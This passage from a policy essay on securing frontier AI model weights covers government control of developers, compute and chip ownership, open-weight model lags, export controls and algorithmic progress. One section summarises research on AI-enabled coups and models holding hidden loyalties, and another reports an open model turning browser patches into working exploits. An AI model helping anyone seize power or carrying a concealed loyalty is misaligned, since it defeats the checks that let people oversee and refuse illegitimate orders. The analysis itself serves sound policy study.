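The dispute matters to the argument for weight security because the seventh premise relies on a careful developer controlling its model, and the government argued successfully that such control could itself be a danger. The dispute could also make the fourth premise harder to satisfy. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency had lost the use of Anthropic's model during the dispute. Trump had just told the NSA, among other agencies, to help protect such models. Section 1513, the strongest federal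 rule on weights, covers only Pentagon contractors, so it would not apply to a developer that the Pentagon shuts out.

### A state-run project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the government would have far more control than this. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that it would start its own project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He imagined the leading developers and cloud companies joining it much as aerospace companies work for the Pentagon. Researchers would work in rooms built for handling classified information, and the computing clusters would be cut off from outside networks and guarded as well as the most secure military bases.

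His case starts with theft. He doesn't believe a private company can stop the Chinese state from stealing its models, and he thinks a stolen model would wipe out the American lead when it mattered most. He also thinks safety depends on that lead. If several American companies were racing each other with China close behind, none could risk slowing down, whereas a single project with a secure lead could spend some months of it on making the AI safe. Finally, he argues that superhuman AI would be so powerful a weapon that it belongs under a military chain of command, checked by courts, elections and the constitution. The alternative, as he sees it, is leaving it to a company's chief executive.

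Ladish sees some of the same advantages. Fewer projects mean fewer places to attack, and even if the law required every company to reach SL5, some would remain weaker than others. He would consider partial nationalisation, or having the government secure the computing facilities while companies do the research. But he wouldn't hand the work over to the government entirely. Hackers have breached the NSA and the FBI, much of the best defensive talent works for technology companies, and the government can't match their pay. He is also "quite worried" about a government with a monopoly on such a powerful technology, and wants new ways of holding it to account.

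*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, discusses this worry. A leader who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can stop the attempt if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a small group controlling those systems no longer needs their consent. This weakens Aschenbrenner's case for relying on existing checks, since many of them depend on people refusing illegal orders. The paper recommends avoiding a centralised project unless other risks make it necessary, and designing any such project to prevent a coup. Its proposed safeguards include sharing access to the strongest AI among several independent bodies, and checking that models won't help anyone seize power or hold a hidden loyalty to one person.

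Some of these safeguards make security harder, because independent overseers need access and a spy could recruit any of them. Aschenbrenner's project would probably protect weights better than separate companies could, but a mistake or abuse by its leaders would affect all the country's most capable AI.

By December 2026 the United States had not announced such a project. A 2025 bill (congress.wiki, 2025) would have had the NSA study when the government might need to get heavily involved and how it might build highly secure AI systems of its own. Five months later the bill had not moved past a House committee. Congress did set up a committee of senior defence officials to forecast AI progress and plan for AI that could do most human jobs, as Lawfare explains.

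### Why companies would underinvest

Government help makes security cheaper, but developers still have to want it. Ladish expects ordinary commercial motives to get companies to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4. He thinks those motives alone won't get them to SL5, which he guesses would cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

The lead-time formula gives a rough idea of what such a bill would mean. If Corvane cuts its computing by a third to pay for security, a competitor that spends nothing extra has 1.5 times as much. With compute and methods each improving threefold a year, that puts Corvane behind by

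ln 1.5 / ln 9 ≈ 0.18 years,

or 2.2 months. The 20% slowdown from isolation in the earlier example adds 2.4 months in the first year, for a total of 4.6. That is barely less than the five months of lead that the security could save at most.

The bargain is worse than that for Corvane, because it gains the five months only over the state that would have stolen the model but loses the 4.6 months to everyone, including American competitors who would never have stolen it and have spent nothing on defence. If those competitors take Corvane's customers and staff, the company has little commercial reason to accept the bargain, even when the country as a whole would gain.

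The Institute for Progress calls this a market failure and proposes a trade. The government would set up "Special Compute Zones", where companies could build clusters of at least five gigawatts with faster permits and help getting power plants built. In return, the companies would have to meet security requirements strict enough to protect their technology from foreign states. Companies that accepted would get their clusters sooner, which could make up for the time lost to meeting those requirements.

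A law imposing the same duty on everyone would remove the disadvantage more directly, but it would fall hardest on small developers. Painter (2025), policy director at the AI testing organisation METR, notes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that some companies have reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person told Painter that such a company might have to stop its research and put the whole team on security. Exempting small companies would prevent that, but their model weights would be easier to steal than those of companies the law covered.

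Companies could also agree among themselves to bear the cost, though they might fear antitrust law. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered in the House in June 2026, would give an antitrust exemption to companies that share information about AI security risks and would protect some agreements to reduce those risks through delay.

### Developers outside the United States

Trump's offer of protection covers "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies". In the same memorandum he told the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technology that threatens American security or competitiveness. A French or South Korean developer with a model good enough to worry American officials might therefore need protection from the agency that helps guard its American rivals. If it accepted American help, it would let that agency look for weaknesses in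 its network.

A developer outside the United States could get help from its own government, but few governments have attackers as skilled as the NSA's to test a company's defences. The Chinese state does, and a Chinese developer that sought its help would have to accept its terms. If a developer without a strong state's help built a model as capable as a well-guarded American one, a thief could steal that model instead.

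## Who else could train a frontier model

Securing a model's weights doesn't stop a competitor that can train an equally good model itself. The argument for weight security therefore has a fifth premise, that few others can do this soon. Outsiders can check this premise better than most of the others, because researchers now estimate how many chips the main companies and countries have and how long rivals take to catch up.

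### The price of a training run

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, and the figures RAND cited in 2024 are for models that rivals overtook long ago. But anyone with an estimate of the total FLOP used in a run can work out its rough cost from a chip's speed and rental price.

The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts other chips into H100-equivalents by their peak speed, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million. For the price, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Its fleet grew that year from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. If it averaged a million, OpenAI paid

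$16 billion / (1,000,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.83 per chip-hour.

Call it $2, and assume that an H100 gets through 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That comes to

(5 × 10²⁶) / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 350 million chip-hours,

or about $700 million. The table does the same sum for three other models. It also gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number.

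| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Rough price at $2 an hour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $700 million | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $90 million | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | $6 million | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 148.2 |

Epoch AI labels the FLOP estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and each score is uncertain by several points. Even so, Moonshot AI seems to have trained a model about as capable as Grok 4 within seven months, using roughly a ninetieth of the compute. If the final training run were the only expense, thousands of companies could afford to train a model a few months behind the frontier.

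Final training runs are far from the only expense. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments instead. In 2025, OpenAI spent around $8 billion on compute for research and training, about half of its $16 billion compute total. A newcomer with $700 million could rent the chips for a run the size of Grok 4's but couldn't afford to repeat the experiments behind it, so it would have to learn the methods from someone else.

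Training a frontier model is also getting more expensive. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. A run with four times the compute of Grok 4's would cost $2.8 billion at the same hourly price.

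### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that the five largest American developers used for all purposes at the end of 2025. The last column, calculated from those estimates, compares each developer's compute with OpenAI's.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Likely range | OpenAI's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1 |
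| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 1.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 2.8 |

By the central estimates, each of them has less than three times the compute of any other. Amazon released a strong open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026. In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have all released models that scored about as well as the best American models had less than a year earlier. That makes at least ten developers that could plausibly get within a year of the frontier, which is a lot if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability with one careful developer.

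More developers could join them, because the chips exist. Epoch AI calculates that the five developers in the table together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest was used for things such as running smaller companies' models, recommending videos and generating images. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI, a direct competitor. A rich newcomer could also rent hardware if an owner were willing.

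A few companies own most of the world's AI compute and could refuse to let others train on it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's records of chip purchases. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. Chinese companies own just over 5%, and that share has been falling. The count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

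The premise that few others could train a frontier model may become truer with time. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. A newcomer would then have trouble finding chips at any price. But OpenAI and Anthropic could still match each other without stealing anything.

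### How far behind the followers are

Outsiders can't see how good a company's private models are, so most researchers measure the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can test. That gap used to be much wider. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Re* (2024), a submission to the US government, put it at roughly two years by comparing GPT-3.5, from March 2022, with a French open-weight model of about the same ability from December 2023. The institute expected more and more developers to be able to train models as good as the closed ones as chips and methods improved.

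The newest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a single scale for models from different years. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the release of its weights and the date when a publicly available closed model first scored as well. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Nobody had published a better open-weight model by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

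For weight security, the 64-day figure matters more. By this index, Anthropic kept Fable 5.1's level of ability from the public for only that long by protecting the model's weights. After that, anyone could download an equivalent model, so even perfect security for Fable 5.1 did little to limit access to that ability.

Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI put the average gap from January to May 2026 at four months, or eight points on its index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of task, in hours of human work, that they can finish half the time, and found a gap of 4.4 months. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions.

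The results probably differ because developers can tune a model to a public test, either deliberately or because the questions turn up in its training data. The private results are therefore probably the better guide to what a model can do on a new problem. However, *How far behind are open models?* warns that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting could lower the private scores and exaggerate the gap.

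Open models are further behind in hacking ability than in general ability, and hacking ability matters more to this argument. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind the leading closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

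How much a six-month lag matters depends on how defenders use the time. A software company can fix many flaws in six months, so Uren (2026), a cybersecurity newsletter, went too far when it declared in June that open-weight progress had made the debate over access to Anthropic's Mythos models moot. But a trailing model can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned fixes from six releases into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each.

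### What these gaps miss

All these measurements start from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka points out that its developer may have reached the same score privately earlier. Suppose Corvane finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a rival finishes an equal model in June and publishes the weights in July. The public gap is three months, but the real gap, from January to June, is five. If Corvane never releases the model, the public gap doesn't include it. Anthropic, for example, doesn't plan to release its Model 2. Spies would probably most want to steal unreleased models like these.

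The open-to-closed gap compares models by whether their weights are free to download, whereas the premise is about who can train a frontier model. A Chinese developer could also keep its best model private, and would then look further behind than it was. Other developers' closed models are much closer to the frontier than any open-weight model is. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days. In mid-April 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were all within three points of one another, which is less than the uncertainty in each score.

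The size of a gap in months also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. Epoch AI's four-month figure is how long ago the best closed models were at the level open models have reached now. Open models trail by eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A follower that improved only as fast as OpenAI did would need that long to reach the current best model.

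A single set of tests also doesn't stay useful for long, because the strongest models eventually get nearly everything right and their scores converge. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore divided the years since 2022 into eras and judged each by the benchmarks that defined the frontier at the time.

Benchmarks measure how well one copy of a model answers. For a contest between states, the most important thing they leave out is how many copies a rival has the chips to run.

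### Which rivals would need to steal

Leading American developers have little reason to steal each other's weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the chips and staff to match each other's models within weeks or months, so a theft would gain them little and risk prosecution. Weight security therefore barely affects how many leading developers have a given capability. Domestic law could affect that number, since the five largest developers are all in the United States.

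A state-backed Chinese developer can also train strong models without stealing weights. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of around 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million, based on what Chinese companies seem to use.

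Either total is plenty for one very large run. To repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days takes

(5 × 10²⁶) / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 145,000 H100s,

and 2 million chips could do that more than a dozen times over at once. At present those chips belong to competing companies, which also need them for customers. A government willing to pool them could train a model larger than anything Moonshot AI has published, though it would have fewer chips left for experiments and for running copies. So the Chinese state has two routes. Theft is the quicker and would bring unreleased models and an exact copy of the best one, but the state could get something close without it.

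A small group, such as a terrorist organisation or a criminal gang, could realistically get a current frontier model only by stealing it. At $2 per GPU-hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Kimi K2.5's training took. But the group would also need Moonshot's data, methods and engineers, and would then only match a model that is free to download. Stealing could be much cheaper, since OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below security level SL3, which should stop operations costing up to $1 million.

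The group can also wait for a comparable model to become available. Recently that has taken about two months for general ability and about six for hacking. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier models within a year. Good security keeps the best model from a small group during that wait, which may be valuable if defenders use the time.

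Some states, like gangs, could get a frontier model only by stealing it. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute behind notable models. A third country with skilled hackers but few chips has no realistic way to train a frontier model. Its hackers would be much better than a gang's, but it would lack the chips to run many copies of a stolen model.

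Weight security is therefore most effective against the attackers who could do the least with millions of copies of a model. It is one of several barriers for China and hardly a barrier for other American developers.

### A limit on other people's compute

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States, rather than steal them, and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. He described this worry in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, while Washington was debating a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and denied ever having wanted such a ban. The danger is the same whether or not the weights are open. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one "trained in secret and handed only to the People's Liberation Army" and to China's security ministry.

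Amodei asks governments to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doesn't include weight security among these requests, but that doesn't mean he thinks it unimportant, since his statement was a reply to a dispute about open models. Still, guarding Anthropic's weights would do little about a model that China trained itself, and Amodei considers limiting compute the most direct remedy.

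Withholding American chips from China limits only China's compute. Amodei argues that China can't overtake the United States without those chips, because more compute makes better models and China can't make enough chips itself. This applies the reasoning behind a compute cap to a rival. Anyone who supports this limit but thinks compute is too crude a measure of danger to justify a domestic cap has to explain why it is good enough to justify limiting China.

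An export control is meant to preserve a lead, which only requires leaving the rival with fewer chips overall. A cap is meant to stop particular models from existing, so it matters a lot if someone can train a dangerous one below the limit. Under an export control, the rival can still choose its training runs, so a country with 2 million chips can repeat Grok 4's training if it gives up something else. Chip controls therefore mean China has to give up more to train military models in secret, but they don't rule it out.

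Chips have also reached China despite US export controls. Chinese records show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with $3 billion of smuggled chips. Rented compute is harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimated that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud providers, and mainly concluded that nobody knows the amount. American policy has also been unsteady. In April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to sell Chinese customers its H200, a more advanced chip than the one Washington had recently restricted.

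The controls have since become stricter. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the investment firm Wing VC, describes a US rule of 31 May 2026 that requires a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the subsidiary is. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, writes that in November the US government and American developers moved against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation at the same time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. China's own chips will replace some of what it loses. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, but Wing VC expects a shortage of fast memory to limit Huawei's output.

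The US government has also tried to control access to models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Such an order can work while a model stays on its developer's servers, but not once the developer publishes the weights, because it no longer controls who can use them.

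Amodei's third request relies more on cooperation. He writes that safety tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might take part because AI-designed biological weapons threaten it too. In January he saw no meaningful way to enforce limits on training in authoritarian countries. If self-interest would lead China to accept tests, it could in principle also lead China to accept a shared limit on training, though inspectors would have to find secret clusters as well as examine finished models.

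### The lead-time formula with measured numbers

These estimates test the lead-time formula, T = ln R / ln(c × e), better than the round numbers used to introduce it. For R, Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the ratio at about seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. For c, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. The table keeps e, the yearly improvement in methods, at the illustrative value of 3.

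| Follower | R | c | Time to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, behind OpenAI | 1.46 | 4 | 1.8 months |
| SpaceXAI, behind OpenAI | 2.83 | 4 | 5 months |
| China, behind the United States (Wang's R) | 7 | 3 | 10.6 months |
| China, behind the United States (Parrack's R) | 9 | 3 | 12 months |
| The same, if China's compute only doubles each year | 9 | 2 | 15 months |
| The same, if China gets no more chips | 9 | 1 | 24 months |
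| A group with $10 million, behind Grok 4 | 69 | 1 | 46 months |

The first two rows use each company's total compute, including what it uses to serve customers, so they are only a rough guide to training compute. They are fairly consistent with the close scores on Epoch AI's index. The last row assumes the group has the best methods available, which it wouldn't have.

The formula doesn't fit the rows for China. It predicts a lag of ten months or more, but Wang puts Chinese developers six to nine months behind, and Raschka's figure for Moonshot AI is about three. China's falling share of the world's chips suggests that its compute has grown more slowly than threefold a year, which makes the mismatch worse. Rented chips explain part of the mismatch. If Chinese companies rent 670,000 H100-equivalents from an American total of 16 million, and have 2 million of their own, R falls to about 5.7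 and T to nine and a half months. For T to fall to three months, R would have to be only 1.7. Chinese developers probably get much of their progress from something other than their own chips, and borrowed methods and distillation are both likely sources.

Parrack concludes from the ninefold advantage that the United States could slow its best models down somewhat and still stay ahead, because the more of the work AI does, the more a country with extra chips gains in research speed and in workers. Parrack also considers how this might fail, for example if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't, or if export controls collapsed. But even if the advantage keeps the United States ahead of China, it doesn't keep any particular model scarce.

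The short gaps also reduce the benefit of security. In the earlier example, better protection cut the chance of an early theft by 40 percentage points. If the thief is a Chinese developer that would have caught up in three to nine months anyway, the expected gain is at most 0.4 times that, or 1.2 to 3.6 months. Isolating its researchers and spending a third of its budget on security would set Corvane back an estimated 4.6 months. For an unreleased model with a full year's lead, the maximum gain would be 4.8 months, about enough to offset that delay.

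## How fast training methods spread and get cheaper

The lead-time formula puts China further behind than observers find, probably because it underestimates the effect of better training methods. The formula represents methods with e, the yearly saving in compute for a given capability, and m, the leader's extra gain from secret methods. The sixth premise of the argument for weight security, that training methods spread slowly, is about how long m lasts. But a leader can lose its lead even if nothing leaks, because a high e lets followers with few chips catch up using methods that everyone knows.

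### Estimating a halving time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores for predicting standard collections of text. They started from the usual rule that prediction error falls as a model gets more weights (N) and more training tokens (D):

error = A / N^α + B / D^β,

where A, B, α and β are constants that they fitted to the data. They then let each weight and each token count for more every year, at a steady rate, to represent better methods. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two improvements multiply. If a year's new methods make each weight as good as 1.5 old ones and each token as good as 1.8, a run of the same size is worth 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as much compute.

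Their estimate was that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months. A year contains 12 / 8.4 ≈ 1.43 halvings, so

e = 2^1.43 ≈ 2.7.

The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to values of e from 6.3 down to 1.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about the same range, citing a 2024 study.

The estimate uses data that stop in 2023 and cover only the main phase of training, not the reinforcement learning that follows and has since become so important. It also assumes that all developers are equally skilled on any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls that assumption clearly false and mentions a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

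The trend, compounded from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute. Ho and colleagues were wary of this number because they hadn't seen even a 10,000-fold saving in their data, and they thought some recent methods might do little for small models.

### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold saving by experiment. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and removed its improvements one at a time. Most of these improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested cut compute by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced. Including other researchers' estimates for better data and a few further changes raised the total to about 76-fold.

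They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold advantage. Increasing weights and training data in equal proportion, a change known as Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, reduced the compute needed at that scale by another factor of 3.7. All other changes contributed a factor of 2.6, for a combined factor of roughly 3,400. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods might have reduced the compute needed by a factor of just 20, less than the gain from better chips over the same time.

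Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped big developers more than small ones. This seems to strengthen the case for weight security only when followers have too little compute to gain much from a leader's methods. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with about 230 times the compute at which the Transformer's advantage reached 352-fold, so a serious follower already gets the full benefit of both big changes. But if the next important method helps only above 10²⁷ FLOP, developers without enough chips to reach that scale couldn't use it even if they stole it.

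The extrapolation is long, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights and K2 has a trillion. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

If the best methods work only at large scale, a cap fixed in FLOP would also slow the gains from better methods, and researchers might not notice a good method in small experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests instead that researchers found methods suited to large runs because compute was growing. In that case, researchers under a cap could look for methods that suit smaller runs, and the cap would slow progress less. Nobody has run the experiment that would decide between the two explanations.

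### Why followers may move faster than the frontier

More recent estimates of e are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale and finds that the compute needed to reach a given score falls sixfold each year among frontier models, excluding those trained on a stronger model's answers. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) estimates a rate more relevant to proliferation, which is how quickly the least compute anyone has used to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. The median across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

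The newest estimate is much lower, at a rate of about 2.5. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four earlier estimates, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models. That is the relevant measure for automated research, but it is only indirectly related to the cost of training a rival model.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly saving in compute | Range |
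|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Main phase of training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same years, extrapolated from small models | 2.1 times | None given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Frontier models | 6 times; 9 by another method | 3–40 for the second method |
| Scher | Followers catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times; forecast of 20 for the next year | 2–200 for the forecast |
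| Epoch AI | A best guess for all training | 10 times | 2–50 |
| Tadepalli | Four sources, mainly the cost of running models | 2.5 times | 1.5–7.5 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points to closer agreement, comparing Ho and colleagues' figure with Amodei's guess of about fourfold and a threefold estimate based on prices. None of these three figures measures how fast a follower can catch up. A follower knows the result is possible, may have heard how the leader got it, and can train on answers from the leader's model.

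Scher's method is rough, and estimates for individual score levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. One commenter thought the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The median was the same when Scher left both models out, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter still thought the estimate was too high, partly because newer models are better tuned to the tests, but agreed that threefold was too low and predicted a roughly 13-fold saving over the following year.

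Comparing a single pair of models can't establish how fast training compute requirements are falling. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that, at that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The ninetyfold difference in compute between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 exaggerates progress for the same reason.

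Higher values of e do make the lead-time formula fit better. If the United States has nine times China's compute and both countries' compute triples every year, the US lead is 12 months when e is 3, 7.8 months (ln 9 / ln 30 ≈ 0.65 years) when e is 10, and 6.4 months when e is 20. The last two are within Dan Wang's estimate of six to nine months. Even an e of 60 gives a lead of five months, longer than Moonshot AI's recent lag of about three.

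### Who gets an old capability, and who gets the next one

A high e speeds up both the access effect and the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. Suppose three developers never increase their compute. Corvane can use 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run, a smaller company 10²⁵ and a university group 10²³. With today's methods, a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so none of them can develop it yet.

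| Developer | Compute per run | Years to reach the capability if e = 3 | Years if e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Smaller company | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| University group | 10²³ FLOP | 7.3 | 3.5 |

If e is 3, Corvane is the only company with the capability for 2.1 years. By the time the smaller company gets it, Corvane's 10²⁶ FLOP does as much as 3 × 10²⁷ would do today, ten times what the capability originally needed. Corvane is always ahead by a factor of ten, but a higher e shortens the time others need to match its earlier capabilities. If e is 10, that time is one year.

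In practice, everyone's compute also gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of chip performance per dollar about every two years, which would shorten the university group's wait from 7.3 years to 5.5. They also note that GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That would mean the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year from improvements in chips and methods together.

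The performance effect protects the public only if the leader's stronger model can prevent the harm that weaker ones do. It may be unable to if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one would be of little use. If a model can already give all the advice that a poisoner needs, Corvane's tenfold advantage adds nothing in that field, and the others catch up completely. Corvane may still be able to run more copies, which would help with defensive work such as checking software for flaws.

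Some fields also favour the attacker at every level of ability. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very good protein model that can't find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. In direct contests such as financial trading, a small advantage can be worth a great deal, but mostly to the leader.

Leading developers won't always be the first to build a dangerous model, either. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A dangerous biological tool of that size could come from a laboratory that nobody thinks of as a frontier developer. Neither a compute cap at 10²⁶ FLOP nor a duty on large developers to guard their weights would affect it.

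### How a method reaches a competitor

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022, so everyone could learn both methods. Developers have since become more secretive. OpenAI explained GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023.

Many developers of open-weight models still publish their methods. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* cites Epoch AI's view that DeepSeek made real innovations in model design. One reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, and another splits a model into many small parts and uses only a few for each token. American developers can adopt these ideas without revealing their own. The leading developers therefore now benefit more from the exchange, which gives the sixth premise some support.

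Pilz and colleagues thought that training methods had come to spread mainly through employees changing companies. They offered this as an observation and did not count the moves. It is consistent with Bowman's point in *The Checklist* that departing staff remember findings that can be stated in a few sentences.

Chinchilla shows how much a sentence can be worth. The main finding, that developers should increase weights and data in equal proportion, saved a factor of about 3.7 at 2023 scale. If Corvane had kept it secret while compute and methods each improved threefold a year, it would have added

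ln 3.7 / ln 9 ≈ 0.6 years

to Corvane's lead, or about seven months. A limit on outgoing data that holds up a terabyte of weights for 93 days does nothing about a conversation over lunch.

If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that differences in the models' design could account for a gain that large and thinks better training data explains much of the progress. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning. An engineer can remember how a company filters its data but can't memorize the data itself, so a developer can guard its data much as it guards weights.

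A few leaked tricks may also give a follower much of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the improvements they studied and got a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9. The gains overlapped, so a follower who already has several good tricks may not gain much from learning the rest.

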